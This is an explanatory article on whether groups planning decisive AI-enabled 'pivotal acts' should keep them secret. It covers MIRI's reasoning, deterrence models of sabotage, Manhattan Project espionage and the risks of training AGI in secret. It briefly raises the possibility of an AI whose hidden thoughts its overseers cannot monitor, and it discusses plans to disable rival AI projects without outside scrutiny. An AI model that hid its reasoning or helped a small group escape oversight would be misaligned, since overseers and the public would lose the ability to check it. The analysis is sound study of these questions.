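# Secrecy versus accountability in planning decisive AI-enabled interventions

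## What is a decisive AI-enabled intervention?

A decisive AI-enabled intervention is a planned use of advanced artificial intelligence meant to change the strategic situation so much that rivals cannot undo it. The idea comes from a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers on AI risk expect one group, or a few, to reach AGI somewhat ahead of everyone else, and expect a less careful group to follow with a system that nobody can control. On that view, the leaders have a short time to use their own AI to prevent this. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), the transcript of an online chat with mostly anonymous participants, Yudkowsky put the gap at three months to two years. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley,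 California, where much of this thinking developed.

A group planning such an act would have reason to hide it, since rivals who learned of it could sabotage the project or strike first. But the act would affect everyone, which is the usual reason for wanting outsiders to examine a group's decision.

There is no public evidence that anyone has planned such an act in detail. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The leading laboratories also have stronger models than they release, so outsiders cannot tell from public products how far ahead the leader is.

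### MIRI's chain of reasoning

The "Strategic background" section of a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2017) contains an early and unusually explicit explanation of why anyone would want such an act. MIRI's researchers worked backwards from the outcome they wanted, repeatedly asking what would most likely have come just before, until they reached something people could work on now.

MIRI wrote that humanity should eventually work out what a good long-run future looks like and bring it about. Nobody can say much about that with confidence today, and anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes. People therefore need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve the harder technical problems. That period cannot begin while some project might cause an existential catastrophe at any moment, so the acute risk must end first. MIRI expected that ending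 it would take a new technology, and that the most likely way to get the technology soon enough was to have AGI develop it. A project would only need to automate a "reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks", rather than build an AI that could do everything.

MIRI called the AI at the end of this chain "minimal aligned AGI". An aligned system pursues what its developers intend, and "minimal" meant that they should give it only the capabilities the job required, because each further capability would make alignment harder. (Some readers took the phrase to mean a *minimally* aligned AGI, one whose developers had done as little safety work as they could get away with. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* corrected them.) The project would also need a long enough lead to allow time for safety work, a detailed understanding of how its system solved problems, and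 tight control of its own information, a condition Yudkowsky spelled out elsewhere. MIRI knew of no project that met all the conditions.

The same clarification corrected a more serious misreading. At least two people had taken the list for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was not trying to build AGI at all. The list described what its researchers would be least surprised to see if things turned out well. Because it is conditional on a good outcome, a reader can accept every step as part of the most likely route to one and still think that route is a bad bet. MIRI granted that other routes, though individually less likely, also deserved effort. It did not claim that whoever held the AGI must act alone or tell nobody, and the developer might be a small startup or a large multinational collaboration. The chain leads to a small secret group only if one adds further beliefs, chiefly that the lead will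 be short and that governments will not agree on anything in time.

Vanessa Kosoy also raised a technical objection to the step to a limited task. In the comments under Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Kosoy doubted that a narrow task makes alignment easier. The operators want the AI to "put a strawberry on a plate" without undesirable side effects, and specifying that condition is very complex. Kosoy argued that what a given agent wants may have a shorter mathematical description. Yudkowsky replied that humans have no tidy utility function to extract. He thought that learning their preferences about unfamiliar, high-stakes outcomes from data gathered in safe conditions would be much harder than training a system to accept correction. If Kosoy is right, the limited AI on which the whole chain depends is harder to build than it appears.

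MIRI's own focus has shifted. Rob Bensinger, explaining its position in the same comments, wrote that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another MIRI leader, felt their past alignment research had failed. By its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) had scaled back its research ambitions and was building a technical governance team. Yudkowsky has since called openly for a halt to AI development, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

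### The pivotal act

AI safety writers use "pivotal act" to mean a decisive intervention that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI. The term was originally broader. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines it as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry calls this definition "guarded" because researchers who want their own project to sound important will be tempted to stretch the term.

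Arbital explains the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, the red ones good and the black ones fatal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is very welcome but not pivotal, while a card that turns a deck with 10% red aces into one with 90% is pivotal. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, would not be pivotal because neither would solve the alignment problem.

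Arbital's examples of qualifying acts include one that stops nobody, in which a limited AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them ten thousand times faster than normal, giving each about twenty-seven years to work on alignment per calendar day. The conflict over secrecy arises mainly with acts that do stop somebody. Another of Arbital's examples is of this kind. It prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, in the good case only temporarily and with "acceptable" collateral damage. The entry leaves open who would decide what is acceptable. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, most people seem to have picked up the term "pivotal act" from context after 2020 without reading the definition, so it helps to check which sense a writer has in mind.

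Yudkowsky's usual example is to build self-replicating microscopic machines that melt every graphics processing unit (GPU) in the world, since developers train large AI systems on these chips. He says he would not actually do this, because machines operating all over the open world would be needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to convey roughly how much power a real pivotal act would take and how far it would be from politically acceptable. He says the act he does have in mind, which he has not named, would be easier to align but also politically unacceptable.

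This leaves outsiders with little to assess. In the discussion *Oh, melting the GPUs would not actually be a pivotal act*, one commenter accepted that MIRI or others might have a workable plan whose details were too dangerous to share, but thought they might also be deluding themselves. Someone in the same thread suggested that any real pivotal act would turn the AI team into a world government. Both are guesses that outsiders can't check without seeing the plans. However, the researcher Andrew Critch has argued that merely intending to carry out such an act makes a team distrustful and rash.

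### Building one act out of bounded tasks

The operators of a limited AI need not tell it what the act is for. In the chip example, the AI might design a device that meets a physical specification, a factory or a different AI system might produce it in quantity, and somebody would then deploy it at a place and time of their choosing. Each order can look like ordinary engineering, and only the people who decide on the sequence know its overall purpose. Arbital's list reflects this division of labour, since an AI that designs or deploys nanotechnology qualifies if it gives *the operators* a direct route to one of the larger goals.

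*Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* considers whether those operators could at least be sure of each step. One participant proposed using AI only on well-specified problems, with a separate "box" for each application. Human reviewers would approve an action only if they understood why it was good, and would reject anything strange even if it seemed to work. Yudkowsky answered that nothing an AI can do under such a rule is powerful enough to save the world. He said an AI that built complete nanosystems would be powerful enough, but people cannot look at a DNA sequence for a protein and reliably foresee the consequences of making it. A participant then suggested designing the nanosystems "the hard way", as engineers would without AI, and automating only the parts that people know how to check. Yudkowsky replied that somebody running stolen code without those limits would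 finish the equivalent of fifty years of research sooner.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed mathematical proof as a solution. He argued that engineers can state the design of a protein or a nanosystem formally and refuse to run any software that lacks a proof of safe behaviour. Yudkowsky asked what such a theorem would state, since a proof about the arithmetic inside a neural network has no evident bearing on whether the AI will harm people. AI systems have since become very good at machine-checked proof, which supports the easier half of Omohundro's case. Yudkowsky's question remains unanswered, because proving theorems better does not show which theorem would establish safety. If Yudkowsky is right, the steps powerful enough to matter are the ones people are least able to check, and an outside reviewer who sees them without knowing their purpose is even less able to do so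 than the operators.

### What a planner might hide

A planner can conceal a plan's existence, method, target and timing. Operational secrecy means withholding any of these so that opponents cannot defeat the plan, and a planner can reveal some while withholding the rest. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister that nobody outside the agency and a few White House offices suspects. Suppose the president announces that the United States will remove the prime minister "by any means necessary" unless he gives up power. The world then knows that something is planned and who the target is, but not the method or the date. If a newspaper instead reports an unspecified covert action against an unnamed leader, the public learns only that a plan exists. In both cases the rest becomes easier to guess, because thousands of people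 can pool what they know and list likely methods and targets.

Secrecy is shallow when outsiders know that somebody is withholding something but not what it is, and deep when they do not know there is anything to ask about. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private dealings such as contracts. She pointed out that only people facing a shallow secret can decide whether to look into it. Pozen turned the distinction into a scale for state secrets, whose depth depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it. The sort of people can matter more than the number. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers hear of the assassination plot, its prospects may change completely, because their job is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination.

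The depth of a secret also depends on how it is described. During the Second World War, Americans expected the government to be developing weapons, but hardly any expected a nuclear one. The atomic bomb programme therefore looks like a shallow secret if described as a weapons programme and a deep one if described as a nuclear programme. It is common knowledge that AI laboratories keep unreleased models, and what those models can do is a shallow secret. Yudkowsky's unnamed act is also a shallow secret, because he has told people he is withholding it. A finished plan to use one of those models against other laboratories, known to only six people in one company, would be about as deep as secrets get. Pozen was writing about governments, whose citizens can claim a right to know what officials do in their name. The public has no such general claim on a private company, even though the company's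 act would affect people outside it.

### Accountability and legitimacy

People use "accountability" for almost anything they like in an institution. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) gives it a narrow, testable meaning. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or the public. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required, so publishing documents is not enough, since no particular forum need ever examine them. Consulting people beforehand is participation, not accountability. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, or as strong as a veto. In Bovens's view, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information, even if nobody ever imposes one.

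He also describes a "problem of many hands," in which outsiders struggle to tell who contributed what to a policy that passed through many people. An act assembled from bounded tasks would have that problem from the start.

Legitimacy is the right to make a decision that binds others, and it does not depend on whether the decision is good. A laboratory might choose the act that saves the most lives without having the right to choose for everyone, and an elected parliament can have that right and choose badly. A body can also be accountable without being legitimate, if it fully explains afterward a decision it had no right to make.

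### The conflict

In this debate, "attack" can mean a preemptive attack, in which one side strikes an opponent it believes is about to act, or a preventive attack, which is meant to stop an opponent from becoming too strong later. A pivotal act that disabled other AI projects would be mostly preventive, since many of those projects would be months or years from building anything dangerous. Its planners therefore could not justify it by claiming that harm was imminent. Rivals who discovered the plan just before it was carried out would have a reason to attack preemptively.

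Secrecy and accountability conflict because surprise requires that few people know of the plan, but people outside the group cannot scrutinize a plan they do not know about. Nobody can reverse the act, so the scrutiny has to come first, when surprise matters most.

Accountability in Bovens's sense normally comes after a decision, which is why irreversibility matters so much here. He allows for exceptions, such as a Danish parliamentary committee that questions ministers about their positions before they leave for negotiations in Brussels. Ministers may have to change course if they fail to convince it. Pozen argues similarly that the assassination plot remains a deep secret even if the public learns of it as soon as the prime minister is dead, because by then nobody can influence the decision.

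The argument leaves some room for accountability. Planners can limit the plan to a few people and still include some outsiders with the standing to object. Surprise may also depend only on keeping the method and date secret, in which case everyone else could still argue about whether such an act should ever take place.

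## Does secrecy prevent sabotage and preemption?

Planners of a decisive intervention have to worry that someone might steal the AI behind it and run it recklessly, or that a rival might attack the project to stop it. Guarding the code helps against theft even if the project is public. Hiding the project is a less certain defence against attack, because rivals who can't see what it is doing will still form beliefs about it and act on them.

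### Keeping the code in

Yudkowsky listed what a careful AGI project would need in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in November 2017 and MIRI published in 2022. Two of the requirements concern secrecy. "Research closure" is a project's ability to keep its ideas, code and methods within a trusted group unless someone decides to release them. "Opsec", short for operational security, is its ability to stop outsiders from stealing them. Adequate opsec would mean that even a major government couldn't take the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff would go through screening like that for a government security clearance, and the code would run on machines without internet access.

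His reason was that he expected a period of a year or more when someone could use a project's leaked code to cause a catastrophe, while its developers were still working out how to use it safely. A thief could skip that safety work, so one leak could eliminate the entire lead that MIRI's argument depends on.

This argument supports guarding code and methods, but not hiding the project's existence or what its leaders mean to do with the AI. If the leaders were bad, security would only protect them. MIRI's own summary of an adequate project, which Rob Bensinger quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's document, lists trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good alongside operational security and closure.

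The standard is hard to meet. Researchers who resign take the project's insights with them, perhaps to a competitor. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the leading companies were far from ready to keep out sophisticated state attackers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, similarly says that American projects probably lack the security to stop China from tracking their technical progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also expects rivals to find out about a secret plan.

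MIRI's handling of the document is a small piece of evidence about secrecy. MIRI had argued for secrecy, but decided that some of its strategic thinking was worth more in public. Bensinger explained that the staff had become less sure of the best path and had come to think that candid conversation in the wider community made a good outcome more likely. The decision concerned ideas about how to run a project, which nobody could use to destroy anything, so it is compatible with keeping dangerous code secret.

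### Rivals with a motive to attack

The best-known argument that rivals would attack is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. The leader could disarm everyone else if it kept control of a vastly superior AI, and would also put them in danger if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

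MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence, which rests on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM rests on disabling a project before it can be used. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the threat therefore works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since developers who expect sabotage have reason to hold back whoever might carry it out. They also think that states have the means to act on the threat. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

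The strongest case for keeping a pivotal act secret is that announcing the plan would give every capable government a reason to wreck it, and the most frightened or reckless of them could act even if the others held back. If the planners are right that somebody else will otherwise build an uncontrollable AI, publicity might bring on the catastrophe the act was supposed to prevent. Neither good intentions nor a good plan would help, because governments cannot verify intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja make the same point about states, arguing that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

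*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, a one-off prisoner's dilemma, both countries would gain the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike made the situation less stable. Including the shared risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation made cooperation possible under some conditions.

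Results like these depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and they support hiding a plan less than one might expect. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country sabotages its rival whether or not it has evidence of a particular plan. A planner facing such a rival gains nothing from concealing the plan's existence, though hiding where it is vulnerable to sabotage might still help.

### A threshold for attack

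A simple model separates the effects. It is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that a rival attacks whenever

q × s × L > C

where q is the rival's belief, from 0 to 1, that a decisive plan exists, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is what the rival would lose if the plan worked, and C is what the attack would cost, including any retaliation. The left side is the loss that the rival expects to avoid by attacking.

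Suppose s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 10. The rival then attacks once q exceeds 10 / (0.5 × 100), or 0.2. If planners can keep q, the rival's suspicion, at 0.1, it doesn't attack, because it would lose 10 to avoid an expected loss of 5. If the plan leaks and q jumps to 1, the rival attacks, because losing 10 now avoids an expected loss of 50.

Suppose a project has no decisive plan, but its rival cannot see inside and puts the chance of a plan at 0.25. Attacking would avoid an expected loss of 12.5, so the rival attacks. A visitor who could have shown the rival that there was no plan would have prevented the attack.

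How much suspicion a project's secrecy creates depends on how many other projects are secretive. Suppose the rival starts out thinking that one project in ten has a decisive plan, and that every project with a plan hides its work. If only three in ten projects without a plan hide theirs, the chance that a secretive project has a plan is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.27, which is over the threshold. If every project without a plan hides its work too, the rival learns nothing from secrecy and q stays at 0.1. Ordinary commercial secrecy therefore gives an AI company some cover, but less as other companies open up, because the ones that remain secretive stand out.

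The threshold itself also moves:

| Situation | s | L | C | Rival attacks if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Attacker expects heavy retaliation | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Plan threatens the rival less | 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Cheap sabotage | 0.5 | 100 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Cheap sabotage, but hard to aim | 0.05 | 100 | 1 | 0.20 |

Cheap sabotage is the most important case. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a low chance of success does little to deter sabotage that costs almost nothing to try, and that some attacks on AI targets need very little investment. If a rival will attempt sabotage on a suspicion of 2%, no serious AI project can look innocent enough to avoid it. The project's managers would do better to make the sabotage fail by concealing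 the system's design, the location of the important machines or the date of any action.

Hiding a plan's existence therefore lowers q, while hiding its method, exact targets and timing mainly lowers s. The second kind of secrecy can hold without the first, since a government may know that a project exists and what it is for but not know where to attack it.

The model assumes the rival is a single, calm decision-maker, but a frightened government may inflate L or ignore C. The model also omits what the first project does after surviving an attack, and the possibility that a rival might prefer to steal the technology or negotiate.

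### Iraq and the danger of not knowing

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a version of this problem in which a state can make a costly military investment that pays off only later, while an opponent watches and may strike first. If the opponent can see the investment perfectly, it can credibly threaten a preventive war, so the state never invests and peace prevails, even when the investment would cause a large shift in power. If the investment might stay hidden, the state may be tempted to finish it secretly and present the opponent with the result. An opponent who knows this may attack without conclusive evidence.

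Their main example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which they discussed in a blog debate, *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013). The US government feared that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, which would have protected Saddam Hussein's rule from American force. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it had less confidence that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time, and it worried more about unlikely disasters, such as Iraq giving a bomb to terrorists. Saddam agreed to let UN inspectors back in September 2002, but their findings were ambiguous. The invaders later learned that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to make them.

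The same theory has to explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, which did have a nuclear weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro argue that North Korea's conventional forces could have inflicted terrible damage on the United States and its allies. A war there would therefore have done them far more harm than a war in Iraq was expected to do, which means a higher C in the model above. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less (a lower L), because Washington already had few military options against the country.

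David Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, disagrees with Debs and Monteiro about Iraq. He thinks that cognitive biases and self-delusion did much to cause the war, and that Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes. On his account, better information would have helped less than they suppose, because the people receiving it didn't want it. Transparency can therefore calm a rival only if the rival is willing to look at the evidence and believe it.

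Saddam also had reasons for secrecy unrelated to any hidden bomb. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion, concluded that he wanted Iran, Israel and his own people to remain unsure whether he had them. He also had reason to fear that inspectors would record the locations of his conventional arms and that his enemies would use the information. An AI company that refused inspection to protect trade secrets might likewise appear to have a weapon.

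In the theory, peace prevails under perfect information because the threat of war deters a state from arming. Applied to a pivotal act, this means that a fully visible plan would probably not go ahead, which is an uncomfortable result for people who favour openness. Those who think the act would be a disaster will welcome that result, while those who think it is humanity's only chance will see openness as surrender. The theory does not show which of them is right about the act.

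### How likely is an attack?

Arguments for secrecy usually assume that discovery would bring a strike. Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined this assumption in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, using three scenarios in which pressure for preventive war might build. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks.

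Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a lead more likely than the usual scenario, in which an anxious rival strikes a leader who meant no harm. A pivotal act that disables other people's AI projects is an attack to preserve a lead. Secrecy would then protect the party more likely to strike, and the other side's suspicions would be reasonable.

The analysis is a political judgement, since there is no record of AGI races from which to calculate frequencies. Hendrycks and his co-authors take close to the opposite view and expect states to act forcefully. Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts, since war between nuclear powers can be very unlikely while hacking, bribery and damaged equipment remain common.

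A government that discovers an American plan may also prefer to let the work go on. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", content to let Americans reach AGI first because it expects to be better at using the technology. Preventive attack would then be counterproductive, and espionage would be a priority. IAPS adds that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Even full knowledge of an American laboratory's work might not alarm these sceptics.

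### Concealment helps one defence and hurts another

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three groups adapted from deterrence theory. A state can deny an attacker success, punish the attacker afterwards, or reassure potential attackers so that they prefer to leave things as they are.

Denial includes active defences, concealment and deception, hardened buildings and software, and spare capacity that lets a project recover. These measures work without threats or promises, so they don't depend on what a rival believes about the defender's character. However, the defender must pay for them in advance. An AI industry also has many weak points, including power lines, chip factories and individual employees, and an attacker can target whichever one the defender has neglected.

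Threatening punishment takes less preparation but is harder to make believable. No one could carry out a missile strike on American data centres anonymously, and the American arsenal is a good reason not to try. But a state that expects to get away with corrupting a training run has little to fear from threats of retaliation. Secrecy could make this worse, because a project that denies having a certain facility can hardly warn others against interfering with it.

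Reassurance may involve transparency about a project, joint development, technology exchange, or even leaving one's AI infrastructure open to attack as a guarantee of good behaviour. Concealment supports denial but undermines reassurance. Mueller notes that a state cannot maximise both its vulnerability and its protection. Openness is also risky, because a rival who learns more about a project may also learn how to attack it. Treaty designers face this trade-off whenever they write inspection rules.

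Some protective measures largely avoid the conflict. A spare data centre or a tested recovery plan threatens nobody, and it makes an attack less likely to succeed even if everyone knows about it. Better tools for identifying saboteurs strengthen the threat of punishment without making the defender look aggressive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, build a wider strategy on such resilience, with the aim of neither winning the race nor slowing it down. For an ordinary AI project, resilience is a good substitute for secrecy. For a project that plans to disarm its rivals, resilience could look like preparation for carrying out the plan, since the rivals would lose their last means of stopping it.

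Rivals' perceptions of AGI matter as much as the technology itself. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI can do, and observes that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so. If a laboratory hides its plans while its executives promise world-changing power, it leads rivals to estimate a high L and gives them no evidence for lowering q.

### Does visibility keep the peace?

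Sarah Kreps, also a political scientist, goes further than Mueller and treats ambiguity as the main danger. In her chapter for the same volume, she argues that great powers miscalculate when they can't tell what their rivals are able or willing to do. Outsiders can count missiles by satellite, but they struggle to assess the data, private code and computing clusters that indicate progress in AI. She compares the coming years to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

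Kreps proposes moderate transparency combined with faster development, so that the ambiguous period ends sooner. Developers would publish test results and disclose new models, and others could track how much computing power they use. Developers could keep a system's architecture and training data secret. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may put itself at a disadvantage. Brundage rejects faster development because he thinks haste is already making companies cut corners on safety and security. His objection does not refute her point about ambiguity, since a slower race could also be transparent.

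In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) considered a world in which countries hold back AI by threatening to sabotage each other. They concluded that it stays stable only if each country can see the others' projects well enough to detect and stop a dangerous one within its "breakout time", the time the project needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Early agreements to avoid secrecy may therefore be critical. One possibility they raise is an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or submarines.

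Such a world would need an odd level of security, one that stops terrorists and other private thieves from stealing a project's AI but lets rival governments observe the work and interfere with it. Yudkowsky's 2017 standard would keep governments out as well. The two positions address different problems, and Barnett and Scher themselves favour an internationally agreed halt over a standoff of mutual threats. Still, rivals would probably lose sight of a project built to the 2017 standard and become more nervous.

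Critics of MAIM doubt that visibility would be enough, because a government would have to know what to look for. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that there is no obvious threshold for launching an attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and the result could be what he and two RAND colleagues earlier called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks the threat is not credible, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

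Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a usable red line. By this they mean fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from research in which AI assists people. They argue that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AIs were designing the next generation by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years.

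Hendrycks and Khoja also don't think that a red line must be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could meet a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts regularly apply imprecise words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would fail to guide anyone, and they want governments to keep talking so that rough lines become clearer.

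Their examples fit some kinds of vagueness better than others. Both sides can see when an attack has blacked out a country's power grid. But the shift from AI-assisted to autonomous research happens gradually inside a company, as AI models take over more of the work. A rival would have to judge how much human direction remained, which is hard even with good access and nearly hopeless without it. Mazarr seems right that the threshold is blurred, but that makes secrecy more dangerous, because rivals are more likely to assume the worst when the threshold is unclear and they can't observe the research.

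Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a state hardens its project and dismisses demands for transparency, others will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Their proposed policy therefore builds in the rise in q from the model above. Mazarr's alternative combines public promises of restraint with better intelligence and more resilient societies. It also calls for more knowledge of rivals' projects, although he would hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry to protect them. Writers who agree on little else thus want rivals to know roughly what a project is doing.

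### What Soviet spies learned, and when

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious test of whether a group can hide a decisive technology. Soviet intelligence infiltrated it despite wartime censorship, guarded sites and a policy of telling workers only what their jobs required.

The Soviets learned that a bomb was feasible before the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, existed. In the autumn of 1941 a source in London, whom historians usually identify as the civil servant John Cairncross, passed on British scientists' conclusion that a uranium bomb would work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British programme, began giving the Soviets his own research at about the same time. The secrecy itself also alerted a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, who noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission.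 In 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to a weapon.

Fuchs moved to New York at the end of 1943. During 1944 he told his courier, Harry Gold, about gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. He went to Los Alamos that August. In February 1945 he described to Gold the plutonium bomb and implosion, which means squeezing the plutonium with explosives to set it off. In June he handed over a fuller description with a sketch and dimensions, and said a test was due in July.

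Another source, Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos who had just turned 19, approached the Soviets in New York in October 1944 and later gave them information on implosion. Soviet intelligence could therefore compare two independent accounts. David Greenglass, an army machinist at the laboratory, provided cruder sketches of the moulds for the explosive lenses in January and June 1945. Harry Truman, who would decide whether to use the bomb, had his first full briefing on it in late April 1945, after he became president and about two months after Soviet intelligence knew how it worked.

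The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, largely a copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. Historians often estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. Even though they had the design, Soviet engineers needed four years because they had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model could use it much sooner if they had access to enough computers to run it, which strengthens Yudkowsky's case for guarding code.

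The episode's implications for preemption are less clear. The Soviets knew of the project for nearly four years and never tried to destroy it. They copied it, as Mueller suggests a fast follower might. But they were America's ally against Germany, they had no practical means of attacking New Mexico, and the bomb was not a plan to disarm them. A government that discovered an imminent act against its own AI industry would have a much stronger motive and easier means. German and Japanese agents never penetrated Los Alamos, so secrecy may have protected the project from the enemies who had a motive to stop it. The Allies sabotaged the production of heavy water in Norway for Germany's nuclear research after learning of it.

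Fuchs and Hall, who leaked secrets from the Manhattan Project, belonged to the scientific staff whom the project had to trust with the design, and both acted from conviction. The leaks are usually blamed on the project's size, since it employed more than 100,000 people, and a plan known to six executives would have fewer people who could leak it. But planners of a pivotal act would also depend on people who care a great deal about the fate of the world, and one of them might come to think that telling somebody was right.

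The narrowest secret was the best kept. Japan had no warning of where and when the first atomic bomb would fall, although the Soviets had known for months how the weapon worked. The planners needed to keep the target and date secret only briefly.

### Which parts of a plan are worth hiding?

The evidence most clearly supports keeping a project's methods secret. Stolen code could give a careless group the same power as a careful one, and details of a weapon help opponents block it. Rivals can know roughly what a project is for without seeing its AI's parameters or source code. Kreps, who wants more transparency than most, would let developers keep their architectures and training data private.

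Timing is also worth hiding shortly before an act. The exact date is more useful to a defender or an attacker than to anyone judging whether the act is justified. If the date leaks, planners may be able to change it, which they can't do with a leaked design.

Exact locations and points of entry should stay secret along with the method, because someone who knows them can defend them. But disclosing the kind of target can reassure governments that planners don't intend to act against. For example, a government with only small training runs has less to fear if it knows that planners intend to stop only those above a certain size. If the kind of target is also secret, that government is left to assume that its own laboratories or army are targets.

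The case for secrecy is weakest for the plan's existence. A rival with good spies will probably learn of it, and one without them may suspect projects that have no such plan. Outsiders also need to know that the plan exists before they can object to anything. But disclosing it raises q to 1, and the rival in the starting case then attacks unless s falls below 0.1. The planners would have to make sabotage fail more than nine times in ten, or convince the rival that it had less to lose. Few groups could do that today. A group that could not would be relying on nobody finding out, and the Soviet case suggests that it might never learn that its secret was known.

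## Which mistakes does secret planning let through?

Keeping a plan secret from rivals also hides it from most of the people who might notice its mistakes. The planners of a decisive intervention could be wrong about whether their AI does what they intend, whether the intervention would work, or whether it would make the world better. Any of these mistakes could ruin the plan even if no rival ever learned of it.

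### A few dozen judges

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo explains how such mistakes could go uncorrected. He is writing about any company that reaches AGI, whether or not it plans a pivotal act. He guesses that the public typically hears of a new capability three to nine months after a leading company has it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that gap, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and enemies who might get the project shut down. AGI would also make the secret easier to keep, since the research would need fewer people.

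Only a few dozen employees would then be responsible for checking whether the newest AI could be trusted. They would report to a similarly small group of executives and selected government officials, who would decide which warnings to take seriously and which remedies cost too much. One of Kokotajlo's examples is a proposal to retrain the AI so that staff could probably monitor its high-level thoughts. Retraining would take a lot of time and money and produce a weaker system, and the people in charge might tell themselves that the AI probably isn't thinking anything terrible.

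Outside experts could challenge that, but each one is a leak risk, so Kokotajlo expects the White House to bring in few of them. The president would know about the project but would lack the expertise to evaluate its safety case, so telling the president would not replace the experts' criticism. Kokotajlo adds that even project leaders with bad intentions would want the president to know, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

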